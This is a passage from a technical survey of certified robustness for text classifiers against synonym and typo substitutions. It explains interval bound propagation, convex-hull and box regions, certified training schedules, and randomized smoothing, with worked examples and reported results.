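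The test somewhat favours the boxes, because similar kinds of alteration produced both the boxes and the test sentences. Some alterations, such as adding "not" to a question, also change the meaning. For the machine questions, the success rate of 1.80% is still very low. Marabou, a slower verifier that gives exact answers, raised it to 11.69%.

A region can also contain sentences that belong to another class. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and got "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the listener is human. If both sentences lie in a verified region, the classifier is guaranteed to give them the same label, so it misclassifies one of them.

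The gap between a region and the actual words matters less for certificates based on word lists. A hull or box built from a list always contains the listed words, so a successful proof covers all of them. The only harm from the points between the words is that the verifier may reject some robust texts. If a word not on the list lies inside the region, the certificate covers it too.

### Searching the hull during training

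The hull is also useful for adversarial training, which trains a network on the most damaging inputs a search can find. The search can follow gradients, which indicate how to increase the error, through the continuous space of the hull. Following gradients is awkward with a word list because its options are discrete.

Zhou and colleagues published one such method in 2020 and Dong and colleagues another in 2021. In the later one, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), every point in a word's hull is a weighted average of the vectors on its list, with weights

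wⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₖ)).

The weights computed from the numbers aⱼ are always positive and sum to 1, so the search can change these numbers freely without moving the point outside the hull. Dong and colleagues take ten gradient steps that increase the classification error, while penalising evenly spread weights to push the point towards a single word. They then update the network and its word vectors to reduce the error at the point found.

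Without that penalty, a convolutional network trained on IMDB kept 61.6% accuracy under the PWWS attack, compared with 75.7% at the chosen setting, probably because training effort then goes to mixtures of words that no attacker can submit. With the penalty, a recurrent network kept 79.0% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 64.7% for the box-based certified training of Jia and colleagues and 20.1% for adversarial training on balls. Its clean accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 88.5% for ordinary training.

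The earlier method, Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble, starts from random points in the hull. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, draw the weights for each point from a Dirichlet distribution, which can favour points near single words or near the average of all of them. They then move the points by gradient steps and train on every point along the way. At prediction time, the classifier draws 16 random versions of the input in the same way and combines its predictions for them.

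If an attacker replaces a word before the classifier sees it, the random points come from the hull of the replacement. Zhou and colleagues therefore train on a larger hull that also includes synonyms of synonyms. The larger hull had the largest effect of any component they tested. Without it, accuracy under the genetic attack on IMDB fell by 45 percentage points from 75.4%. In their main IMDB comparison, a recurrent network trained with their method had an accuracy of 88.2% on clean text and 77.2% under the same attack, compared with 76.8% and 64.3% for certified training.

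Neither method produces a certificate. A certificate needs an upper limit on the error over the whole region, but a gradient search gives only a lower limit on the worst error, because it tests particular points and may stop at a local maximum. Random sampling can support a probabilistic guarantee, as in *SAFER*, but this requires a proof of how much the averaged prediction can change when a word changes, which Zhou and colleagues don't give. One could run a verifier on either network after training, but Huang and colleagues found that interval bounds are very loose on networks that weren't trained for them, so few texts might receive certificates.

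### The case for each region

Stating a guarantee over a word list lets anyone read the list and object to it. Bouri and colleagues (2026) still state theirs this way, using distance only to choose the words.

Hulls, boxes and simplexes can all prove that same guarantee, so the choice among them depends on how much computation they need and how tight their bounds are. The hull is the smallest convex region that contains the word vectors, so it suits gradient searches and computing exact bounds for a first layer. The box takes the least computation to propagate through a deep network, and training can make its bounds somewhat tighter. The dilated simplex is worth using when the attacker may change only a few words.

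Using a ball in embedding space instead of a word list changes the guarantee, so the choice needs its own justification. A ball requires no dictionary, works with verifiers designed for images, and allows a fair comparison of two networks that use the same vectors. Several verifiers for transformers, the type of network behind BERT, use balls. A ball also covers nearby words that nobody thought to list, which partly answers the objection that real attackers don't keep to the defender's list.

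A ball certificate does imply a word-list certificate if the ball is large enough. Let dᵢ be the distance from the original word at position i to the farthest word in its substitution set. A Euclidean ball around the whole text contains every combination of substitutions exactly when

ε² ≥ d₁² + d₂² + … + d_L².

For a review with 100 changeable words, each with a synonym at distance 0.5, the radius would have to be at least 5. If at most δ words can change, only the δ largest distances count, so a limit of three changes would require a radius of about 0.87.

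## Interval bound propagation from word vectors to the predicted label

Interval bound propagation (IBP) propagates the bounds of the box around each substitution set through the network to the class scores. If only one class can have the highest score within the resulting bounds, the text is certified. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used the method to train image classifiers in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, and the two 2019 papers on text adapted it to words. Although its bounds are loose, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places IBP at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training.

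### The rules

The first step turns words into limits. For position i and coordinate j of the word vector φ(w), the limits are the smallest and largest values in the substitution set:

ℓᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all w in S(x, i).

A word without replacements has equal limits in every coordinate.

Most of a network's arithmetic consists of affine functions, which are weighted sums plus a constant, z = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ + b. Convolutions and averages of word vectors are of this kind. The sum is largest when each positive weight multiplies an upper limit and each negative weight multiplies a lower one:

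- upper limit = (sum of aⱼuⱼ over positive aⱼ) + (sum of aⱼℓⱼ over negative aⱼ) + b
- lower limit = (sum of aⱼℓⱼ over positive aⱼ) + (sum of aⱼuⱼ over negative aⱼ) + b

Programs usually store an interval [ℓ, u] as a centre, (ℓ + u)/2, and a radius, (u − ℓ)/2. The new centre is the sum of the old centres weighted by aⱼ, plus b, and the new radius is the sum of the old radii weighted by |aⱼ|.

After a weighted sum, a network usually applies an activation function to each value. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The sigmoid maps any number into the range 0 to 1, and tanh maps it into −1 to 1. None of these functions decreases as its input grows, so the new limits are the function's values at the old limits.

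Weighted sums and activations are enough for simple feedforward and convolutional networks. Jia and colleagues added rules for two further operations. One is the product of two varying numbers, which occurs in attention (a mechanism that compares words and weights them by relevance) and in LSTMs (recurrent networks that read a text word by word and update a running memory). If one factor stays fixed, the product is a straight-line function of the other, so its extremes lie at the ends of the intervals. Four corner products therefore settle the matter:

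lower limit = min(ℓ₁ℓ₂, ℓ₁u₂, u₁ℓ₂, u₁u₂), and the upper limit is the maximum of the same four.

If one factor lies between −1 and 2 and the other between 3 and 4, the products of their endpoints are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the product lies between −4 and 8. For a dot product, the verifier adds the lower limits of the separate products to get the lower limit of the sum, and does the same with the upper limits.

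The other operation is the softmax, which attention uses to turn scores into weights that sum to 1. The weight of item c is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

upper limit = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + sum of exp(ℓⱼ) over all j ≠ c).

Exchanging u and ℓ gives the lower limit.

Finally, the verifier certifies the text if the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score.

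For example, suppose a text has one replaceable word, whose three listed options have the vectors (1, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2). A small network computes two hidden values, h₁ and h₂, and then a score for each label.

| Value | Formula | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | first coordinate | 1 | 2 |
| v₂ | second coordinate | 0 | 2 |
| h₁ before activation | 2v₁ − v₂ − 1 | −1 | 3 |
| h₁ | ReLU of the line above | 0 | 3 |
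| h₂ | ReLU(v₁ + v₂) | 1 | 4 |
| Positive score | h₁ + h₂ + 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Negative score | h₁ | 0 | 3 |

If the correct label is positive, the final test fails because the lower limit of the positive score, 2, is less than the upper limit of the negative score, 3. But these two limits can't occur together, since the positive score is 2 only when h₁ is 0 and the negative score is 3 only when h₁ is 3. Subtracting the negative score from the positive score before taking limits avoids the problem. The resulting margin is h₂ + 1, which lies between 2 and 5, so the text is certified. The actual margins of the three words are 2, 4 and 4. The subtraction adds almost no computation when the last layer is affine, because the difference of two weighted sums is another weighted sum. Huang and colleagues compare the limits of the separate scores. Jia and colleagues' IMDB networks don't need the subtraction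 because they produce a single score whose sign determines the label.

### Why the limits are sound

We can list all the values that the network computes so that each depends only on earlier ones. We can then prove by induction along the list that every value lies within its limits on every text in the perturbation space.

1. At the start of the list are the coordinates of the word vectors. Whatever word the attacker puts at position i, it belongs to S(x, i), and the limits are the minimum and maximum over that set.
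2. Now take a later value and suppose that the claim holds for everything before it. The network computes this value from earlier ones by one of the operations above. The rule for that operation gives limits that contain every result it can produce from inputs within their own limits. On the text in question the inputs are within their limits, so the result is too.
3. The claim therefore holds for the class scores. If the lower limit for the correct class y exceeds the upper limit for class k, then on every allowed text the score of y is above the score of k.

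Interval bound propagation (IBP) does not enumerate the texts, so 10³¹ variants are no harder to certify than ten. It also works for any arrangement of layers, so certifying a new kind of network requires only a sound rule for each new operation. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) implements IBP in Lean, a program that checks proofs, so that Lean can check certificates against a formal definition of the network.

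The proof assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines how rounding affects the guarantee. If the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, the interval always contains the exact result. It may still not contain the deployed network's output, because a rounded sum depends on the order in which the hardware adds the terms, and that order can differ between machines or even between runs. A verifier could guard against ordinary rounding errors by requiring a margin slightly above zero, but an attacker who designs the network can amplify them.

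George and colleagues point out that a certificate computed with the wrong padding convention (how the program fills out short texts to a common length) is a valid proof, but about a different computation from the one the classifier runs.

### Running time

The affine rule takes two matrix multiplications instead of one, and the product rule takes four multiplications instead of one, so checking for a certificate takes about as much computation as a few ordinary predictions. Jia and colleagues checked 1,000 IMDB reviews in 5 seconds, or 5 milliseconds each, on a convolutional network they had trained for certification. The genetic attack took more than 2,000 times as long because it maintained 60 candidate texts per review for up to 40 rounds. Unlike a failed certificate, however, a successful attack produces a text that fools the classifier.

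Huang and colleagues count two passes through the network for each text, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper, regardless of the budget. The first layer takes somewhat more work because they evaluate it at every corner of the simplex, of which there are at most about 49 for an SST sentence.

### Applying a layer before drawing the box

The bounds depend on the stage at which the verifier computes them. Suppose three interchangeable words have the vectors (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and the classifier's score is v₁ + v₂ − 1, where a positive score predicts a positive review. Each word scores 1, so substituting one for another doesn't change the score.

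If the verifier draws the box first, both coordinates range from 0 to 2. The affine rule then gives a lower limit of 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper limit of 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Zero lies between these limits, so the verifier cannot certify the prediction. The limits come from the corners (0, 0) and (2, 2), and no word has its vector at either corner.

If the verifier applies the layer to each word first, it gets the scores 1, 1 and 1. Their minimum and maximum are both 1, so the verifier certifies the text. Both calculations are sound and use the same classifier.

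The same method works for any function of a single word and takes one evaluation per listed word. Jia and colleagues note that the verifier must compute its bounds before the network combines information from several words. After that point, it would have to evaluate combinations of words, whose number multiplies with each position. A plain weighted sum over positions is an exception. The attacker chooses each word independently, so the verifier can find the lowest contribution at each position and add these to get the lowest value of the sum.

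Huang and colleagues use the idea in their first layer. They pass each corner of the simplex through the layer, including its activation function, and take the minimum and maximum of each output. As with a hull, the corners give exact limits for the affine part, and these limits stay exact after an increasing activation because it preserves order. In the example above, with a budget of one, the corners are the three words and the result is again exactly 1. From the second layer on, they use the ordinary interval rules.

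The trained word layer of Jia and colleagues relies on the same idea. It replaces the GloVe vector g(w) of each word by

φ(w) = ReLU(A·g(w) + c),

where training chooses the matrix A and the vector c, and the verifier draws the box around the results.

Jia and colleagues tested two alternatives on IMDB. One left out this layer, and the other kept it but drew the box around the GloVe vectors before applying the affine rule. With either alternative, they could train a convolutional network to no more than 52.2% certified accuracy on their development set, compared with about 72% for the normal arrangement. The second alternative is the more informative test because it changes only the order of layer and box, not the form of the network.

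The learned layer also made most of the boxes smaller. Jia and colleagues measured the average width of the box around each word and its neighbours, relative to how widely each coordinate varies over the whole vocabulary. After certified training, the box was narrower than in the GloVe space for 78.2% of the words that have neighbours. After ordinary training, which does not reward narrow boxes, the figure was 54.5%, little better than chance.

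### How intervals lose correlations

Drawing the box late helps only at the input, and IBP keeps losing information further into the network. For example, let a be a number between 0 and 1. Then 1 − a is also between 0 and 1, and adding the two intervals gives a range of 0 to 2 for a + (1 − a), even though the sum is always 1. Each step is exact for the intervals it receives, but an interval records only the range of one value, not which values occur together. The addition therefore has to allow for a and 1 − a both being 0 or both being 1.

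The softmax rule has the same defect. If two words have attention scores that each range from 0 to 1, the rule gives each weight a range of about 0.27 to 0.73. Both ranges are exact, but together they allow the two weights to sum to as much as 1.46.

Affine layers also lose information in this way, although the affine rule is exact for each output on its own. Two outputs computed from the same inputs usually rise and fall together or in opposition, and the box around them does not capture this relationship. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) notes that, among the verifier families it compares, IBP is the only one that does not treat affine layers exactly. The others track linear relations between values.

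As a result, two networks that give identical answers on every input can differ in what IBP proves about them. Consider the function that equals 1 for x below 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0 from there on. Here are two ways to compute it:

- 1 + ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x)
- ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x between 0 and 2, the true range is 0 to 1. In the first formula, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1 and ReLU(x) between 0 and 2, so IBP gives a range of −1 to 2. In the second formula, 1 − ReLU(x) lies between −1 and 1, and the outer ReLU sets negative values to 0, so IBP gives the exact range of 0 to 1. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) makes the same point with two networks for this function.

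This loss of precision can easily prevent IBP from certifying a robust network. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, illustrate this with a small network that has one hidden layer and two inputs, each ranging from −1 to 1. The lowest true margin is 0.3, so the network is robust, but IBP can only show that the margin is at least −0.6.

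### Why depth makes it worse

At each layer, IBP takes the box from the previous layer, including the points that no text can reach, and draws a new box around everything the layer could produce from it, so the excess compounds. Suppose that each layer has no activation function and turns a pair of numbers (p, q) into (p + q, p − q), and that both inputs can vary by 1 in either direction. After one layer, each output can vary by 2, and IBP finds this exactly. The second layer computes (p + q) + (p − q) = 2p and (p + q) − (p − q) = 2q, so each output can still vary by only 2, but IBP doesn't account for the cancellation and gives 4. After ten layers, each output can vary by 32, and IBP gives 1,024.

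For matrices W₁, …, W_L and a vector r of input radii, the exact radii and those from IBP are

|W_L … W₁| r and |W_L| … |W₁| r,

where the bars replace every entry by its absolute value. The exact formula multiplies first, so terms with opposite signs can cancel. IBP removes the signs at every layer. Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the exact width to the IBP width the tightness, so a tightness of 1 means that IBP loses nothing.

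Training usually begins with random weights. For a network with such weights and two affine layers with 500 hidden values between them, the expected width of the tightest possible output interval is about 0.056 times that of the propagated interval. This ratio falls like 1/√d as the number of hidden values d grows, because a sum of d terms with random signs grows only like √d, while the sum of their absolute values grows like d. Depth is much more harmful, because each further pair of layers multiplies the ratio by another such factor. With four layers of this width, the ratio is at most 0.003. ReLU makes the loss of tightness slightly smaller, by a factor of about √2 for two layers.

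For two affine layers, IBP is exact only if, for every input and every output, all the paths between them through the hidden layer change the output in the same direction. A network whose weights are all positive or zero meets this condition, but it can't represent much. Mao and colleagues show that when the two layers combine into a d × d matrix, a network that meets the condition can freely choose the signs of only 2d − 1 of the matrix's d² entries.

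Training can bring a network close to this condition. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.001 for a four-layer convolutional network after adversarial training and 0.803 for the same architecture after IBP training. So the looseness depends on the weights as well as the architecture. For text, Huang and colleagues tested only networks with few layers and warned that the bounds would probably loosen with more.

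An LSTM is in effect a very deep network, because it applies the same layer once for every word. At each word it updates its memory c by

new c = f·c + i·g,

where g is the new content and the gates f and i, both between 0 and 1, control how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new content to add. The network computes both gates from the same inputs, so they may well be strongly correlated.

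Suppose that f = a and i = 1 − a for some a between 0 and 1, and that the old memory and the new content both equal 1. The memory then stays at 1, but IBP gives a range of 0 to 2 after one word, as in the sum above, 0 to 3 after two, and 0 to t + 1 after t. By the end of an average IMDB review of 234 words, the range is 0 to 235. In a real LSTM, a tanh limits the memory to between −1 and 1 before the rest of the network uses it, so the range that reaches later steps can't grow without limit. But a range of −1 to 1 gives the verifier no information, because every tanh output lies within it, and it also widens the limits on the gates at the next word.

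Jia and colleagues found that LSTMs were harder to certify than convolutional networks on IMDB and suggested their long chains of computation as a reason. They also showed that length alone does not make certification impossible. They trained an LSTM to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while the attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. The LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. Presumably it had learned to close its gates to the middle words, so their wide boxes never reached the memory. However, the sequences had at most ten words, and a sentiment classifier can't ignore most of a review.

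### What interval analysis can certify in principle

Although interval bounds are loose for some networks, Baader and colleagues proved that accurate networks with tight bounds exist. For any continuous function on a bounded, closed region and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP limits are within δ of the function's true range on every box in the region.

If each text in a finite collection has a box, and no positive text's box touches a negative text's box, then a continuous function can equal 1 on all the positive boxes and −1 on all the negative ones. Some ReLU network therefore classifies every text correctly with an IBP certificate. If two boxes with opposite labels overlap, no network that starts from those boxes can certify both texts, because a point in the overlap would need both labels. This is true even if the texts have no variant in common. A learned word layer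 can help by moving the boxes apart.

The error δ in the theorem cannot be removed. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, labeled negative, positive and negative. A perfectly robust classifier would give each point's label to everything less than 1 away from it, and a network with a single hidden layer can do this. But there is no ReLU network, of any size or shape, for which IBP can prove this robustness at every radius below 1.

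The reason is again a loss of correlation. The score must change sign at −1 and at 1, so it is zero at both. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a network has the same output at two different points, the IBP limits for some interval strictly between them include that output. Here, the score is positive throughout that interval, but the IBP limits include zero.

A stronger result holds for networks with one hidden layer, even when there are gaps between the regions. If the points are 2 apart with alternating labels and the required radius is only 0.5, no such network can have IBP proofs for nine or more points. This suggests that some depth is useful for certification, even though each added layer tends to loosen the bounds.

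Some of these limits also apply to more precise methods. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied which piecewise linear functions a ReLU network can represent so that each method's bounds are exact. IBP can be exact for all monotonic functions of one variable but not for |x|, which methods that keep linear relations can handle. With two variables, every method that treats each ReLU separately fails even on the maximum of x and y, which a ReLU network can compute as y + ReLU(x − y). For x and y between 0 and 1, IBP gives this formula a range of 0 to 2, but the true range is 0 to 1. A verifier with its own rule for the maximum gets the exact range.

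The existence theorem also gives no practical way to find a suitable network. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended it from ReLU to sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions, but the size of their construction grows exponentially. They also proved, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no efficient general construction exists, even if one starts with a robust network and only needs an equivalent one that IBP can certify. In practice, researchers look for such networks by training. Gowal and colleagues found that IBP bounds can be quite weak for networks in general, but that training with a suitable loss and a carefully chosen schedule adapts the network so that the bounds become tight.

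## Training a classifier so that it can be certified

IBP certifies almost nothing on a network trained in the ordinary way. Jia and colleagues measured the certified accuracy of networks they trained in three ways: on the original texts alone, on those texts plus four random variants of each (data augmentation), and with a loss that contains the interval bounds (certified training). The bag-of-words networks in the table average or add up the word vectors, so they ignore word order.

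| Task and network | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 0.8% | 3.5% | 68.9% |
| IMDB, convolutional | 0.1% | 0.3% | 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, bag of words | 2.3% | 7.7% | 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention | 1.4% | 1.4% | 72.4% |

Part of the reason is that ordinary networks are fragile. The genetic attack leaves the ordinary IMDB networks with less than 10% accuracy, so a verifier has little to certify. Loose bounds also contribute. Huang and colleagues tried every permitted text on SST and found that their ordinary network was robust to any three substitutions on 69.8% of the test sentences, yet IBP failed to verify most of those sentences.

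Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this looseness, because its loss depends only on the scores at the original text. Large positive and negative weights can cancel in those scores, but IBP doesn't account for that cancellation.

### A loss that contains the bounds

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the softmax probability of the correct label. The loss falls when the correct label's score rises and grows when any other score rises. Computing the cross-entropy from the lower bound on the correct label's score and the upper bounds on all the others therefore gives an upper bound on the loss over the whole perturbation space.

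In the small network of the previous section, the positive score lay between 2 and 8 and the negative score between 0 and 3. If "positive" is correct, the bound is the loss for a positive score of 2 and a negative score of 3, which is log(1 + e) ≈ 1.31. The worst of the three actual words has a margin of 2 and a loss of about 0.13, so the remaining 1.18 comes from the looseness of the bound. Training on the bound penalises this looseness along with any real vulnerability to substitutions.

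Jia and colleagues minimise, over all training texts, the sum of

(1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · upper bound,

where κ is between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues use the same two terms but attach κ to the ordinary loss and 1 − κ to the bound, so a large κ means opposite things in the two papers. In the notation of Jia and colleagues, the final weight on the bound was 0.8 for IMDB and 0.5 for SNLI, while Huang and colleagues ended at 0.75.

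The usual gradient method works here because the bounds are computed from sums, products, absolute values and activation functions. It calculates how each weight affects the bounds and adjusts the weight accordingly. Mao and colleagues showed in image experiments that this can make the bounds far tighter.

With two labels, a text has a certificate exactly when the bound on its loss is below log 2 ≈ 0.69, the loss of a classifier that gives each label 50%. A network that ignores its input can reach a bound of 0.69 on every text, because its bounds are perfectly tight. Ignoring the input is an easy way to reduce the bound early in training, when the intervals are enormous, which is probably one reason researchers introduce the bound gradually.

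### Growing the box

Gowal and colleagues had found, for images, that training goes better if the region starts small. Jia and colleagues do the same by shrinking each word's box towards the original word. For the word xᵢ and coordinate j, the limits ℓᵢⱼ and uᵢⱼ become

- φ(xᵢ)ⱼ − ε(φ(xᵢ)ⱼ − ℓᵢⱼ) and
- φ(xᵢ)ⱼ + ε(uᵢⱼ − φ(xᵢ)ⱼ).

The box is a single point at ε = 0, where training is ordinary, and reaches its full size at ε = 1. If the original word has the value 1 in some coordinate and the limits are 0 and 4, then ε = 0.5 gives limits of 0.5 and 2.5. A shrunken box usually leaves out some of the synonyms, so its bounds don't prove robustness to the whole word list. They only prepare the network for the full box, which the verifier always uses at test time.

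Both ε and κ increase linearly from zero over 20 to 50 epochs (passes through the training data), depending on the network. Training then continues with both at their final values and stops based on certified accuracy on held-out development texts. To test which part of the schedule mattered, Jia and colleagues held one or both values at their final level from the start. The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 IMDB development reviews.

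| Network | Both rise | Full box from the start | Full weight from the start | Both full from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 68.8% | 46.6% | 69.8% | 66.3% |
| Convolutional | 72.5% | 67.6% | 74.5% | 65.3% |
| LSTM | 62.5% | 43.7% | 63.0% | 62.0% |

Starting with the full box lowered the convolutional network's score by 5 points and the other two networks' scores by about 20. Raising κ slowly brought no benefit, although earlier experiments by the same group had suggested that it would. The last column complicates the case for growing the box, because the bag-of-words network and the LSTM lost very little when both values were at full strength from the start. Their large losses came from combining a full box with a slowly rising κ. Perhaps the network first learns as it would in ordinary training, and training on the bound then has to undo this, but Jia and colleagues don't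 explain the result. Sampling error on 1,000 reviews is about 1.5 points, so the smaller differences mean little.

Huang and colleagues schedule only the weight and report that this works well. Their region allows three substitutions in a short sentence, so it is much smaller than a box in which every word of a review may change.

Some networks need more training before the bounds are introduced. The LSTM that had to compare the first and last words of a sequence got stuck in poor solutions unless it first trained for 50 epochs without any bounds.

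An epoch of certified training took two to four times as long as an ordinary one across the networks of Jia and colleagues.

### Why training on altered texts is different

Data augmentation and adversarial training also expose the network to substitutions, but they work from the other side of the worst case:

loss on any one altered text ≤ worst-case loss ≤ interval bound.

Augmentation lowers the loss on randomly chosen variants, and adversarial training lowers it on the most damaging variant that a search finds. Both losses are lower bounds on the worst-case loss, so they can fall while it stays high. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a small bound guarantees that the worst-case loss is small too.

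Random variants are a particularly weak substitute for searched ones when a text has many possible variants. Dong and colleagues compared random augmentation with their own search inside the convex hull. Under the genetic attack, random augmentation trailed by 46.0 points on IMDB but by only 7.8 on SNLI, where the texts are short. A search finds harder cases, but it has to run again at every training step because the network keeps changing. Jia and colleagues left adversarial training out of their comparison for that reason.

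Huang and colleagues did include it, using HotFlip to find the altered texts, and measured the resulting accuracy by enumeration. The table gives this accuracy on SST for up to three changes.

| Training | Synonyms | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.8% | 10.3% |
| Data augmentation | 71.6% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial | 74.6% | 25.8% |
| Certified | 76.5% | 73.1% |

For synonyms, certified training is less than 2 points ahead of adversarial training. Its advantage is large for typing errors, which allow far more possible perturbations. Enumerated accuracy doesn't depend on how tight the bounds are, so certified training made the networks themselves more robust. It also lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

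Certified training also changed the kind of errors that remained. When the genetic attack fooled Jia and colleagues' certified convolutional network on IMDB, it nearly always changed only a couple of words. Errors that required many simultaneous changes almost disappeared, whereas they remained common with data augmentation.

### Training the word vectors

The learned word layer of Jia and colleagues and the counter-fitted input vectors of Huang and colleagues both raised certified accuracy because the width of the first box affects every interval after it. However, counter-fitting pulls pairs of synonyms together without accounting for the box that a verifier will compute.

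A direct remedy is to train the vectors for narrow boxes, as proposed by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. For each word w, they take the largest distance to any of its synonyms in every coordinate and add these up to get a width D(w). They then minimise

D(w) − (average of min(d(w, v), α) over randomly chosen words v) + α,

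where d(w, v) is the sum of the coordinate differences between two words. The first term narrows the box. The second pushes unrelated words apart, but only up to a distance α, which they set to 10. Without it, chains of synonyms would drag words with different meanings together and the classifier could no longer distinguish them. A small α gives tight bounds and poor clean accuracy, and a very large one widens the boxes again.

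The table gives certified accuracy for their convolutional networks. Yelp is a large collection of customer reviews with positive and negative labels.

| Training | IMDB | Yelp | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP training | 76.73% | 88.72% | 69.15% |
| New vectors, then one ordinary epoch | 72.37% | 89.51% | 66.86% |
| New vectors with IBP training | 84.78% | 93.66% | 76.95% |

The middle row is striking because the network itself was never trained on interval bounds. More epochs of ordinary training reduced its certified accuracy, which is consistent with ordinary training letting the intervals widen again. IBP training with the new vectors needed half as many epochs as IBP training alone, and took half an hour on one graphics card for IMDB.

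Penalising only the box's width along its widest coordinate, instead of the sum of its widths along all coordinates, reduced certified accuracy on IMDB from 84.78% to 60.60%.

Some of the gain on IMDB comes from the choice of vocabulary. Wang and colleagues kept every word that has a GloVe vector, including words that Jia and colleagues had deleted because they were outside the counter-fitted vocabulary. With the smaller vocabulary, the combined method certifies 82.40% and IBP training 76.16%, so the improvement shrinks from 8 points to 6. The comparison with the original work is less reliable because Wang and colleagues list 67.83% for the earlier convolutional network, while Jia and colleagues reported 74.2%.

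They also trained on only some of each word's synonyms and then certified against all of them. Results from plain IBP training got worse quickly as the share of known synonyms fell, while those from the network with new vectors and ordinary training stayed fairly stable. Moving a word's known synonyms closer probably moves some of the others closer too.

### Objectives that do without interval bounds

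Interval bounds are too loose for BERT, so training methods for large models rely on randomized smoothing instead. The classifier averages its predictions over many random alterations of the input, and a theorem bounds how far a substitution can move that average. Ye and colleagues used random synonym substitutions in *SAFER*, and other methods add random noise to the network's internal values. Because the classifier estimates the average from samples, these certificates hold with high probability, not certainty.

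Ye, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *UniT*, brought both kinds of randomness into one framework and added a training term. Let z be the network's internal representation of the original text, z′ that of an altered text, and m the margin after adding a little random noise to z. The loss is

cross-entropy on the altered text + β · max(‖z′ − z‖ − α · max(m, 0), ξ),

where α, β and ξ are constants. The distance ‖z′ − z‖ keeps the representation stable under substitutions, and the margin term rewards a last layer that tolerates small shifts. With random substitutions, this raised certified accuracy on IMDB from 85.36%, for the loss used in *SAFER*, to 89.04%, at about twice the cost of computing the ordinary loss. Most of the gain came from the distance term, which reached 88.08% alone.

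The loss in *UniT* uses sampled texts, so like data augmentation it doesn't lower an upper bound on the worst case. The guarantee comes entirely from the averaging. The averaging presumably also explains why the certified accuracy, 89.04%, is oddly higher than the model's reported clean accuracy, 87.87%. This is possible if one was measured on the averaged classifier and the other on the underlying network.

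For the version with noise, the certified ball must be large enough to contain every combination of substitutions. An earlier method, CISS, used IBP to estimate the required radius deep inside the network. *UniT* adds the noise to the word vectors instead, where the radius can be computed exactly from the distances between synonyms. With the same training term in both, this change raised certified accuracy on Yelp from 89.22% to 91.24%. *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also approximates word substitutions by random smoothing, mainly to reduce the computation needed for robust training.

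Work from 2025 and 2026 penalises the network's sensitivity directly. Bouri and Saoud compute, for every input coordinate j, a number Mⱼ that the derivative of an output never exceeds in absolute value, anywhere in the input domain. If a substitution moves coordinate j by dⱼ, the output F then satisfies

|F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ M₁|d₁| + … + Mₙ|dₙ|.

The training loss is (1 − β) times the cross-entropy plus β times a penalty, which is the sum of these numbers. The penalty needs no synonym list, which is an advantage if the attacker's list is unknown.

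*S-GBT*, the 2026 sequel, also penalises bounds Tⱼₖ on the second derivatives, which describe how quickly the sensitivity changes. Its new limit is the sum above plus ½ΣTⱼₖ|dⱼ||dₖ|. Since the added term is never negative, the new limit can't be tighter than the old one for the same network, although Bouri and colleagues present the result as a tighter guarantee. Any benefit must therefore come from the penalty's effect on training. The new limit could be tighter if the first term used the derivatives at x instead of their maximum over the whole domain.

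The results don't show whether the new method has an advantage over the older one, from 2025. Bouri and colleagues report "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, but this is accuracy under the particle swarm attack, counted only among texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. Its clean accuracy was 63.3%, so it classified about 57% of all texts correctly under attack. The 2025 method scores 67.3% in the same comparison, which puts it ahead if that figure counts all texts. The baselines' scores under attack are all below their clean accuracies, which is consistent with counting all texts, while the new network's score is far above its clean accuracy.

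## Tighter bounds for recurrent networks and transformers

Certified training tightens interval bounds by changing the network. Another approach keeps the network fixed and uses a verifier that tracks how the network's values depend on one another. The two main methods of this kind, linear relaxation and zonotopes, matter most for recurrent networks and transformers, where interval bound propagation (IBP) is especially loose.

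### Linear functions instead of constants

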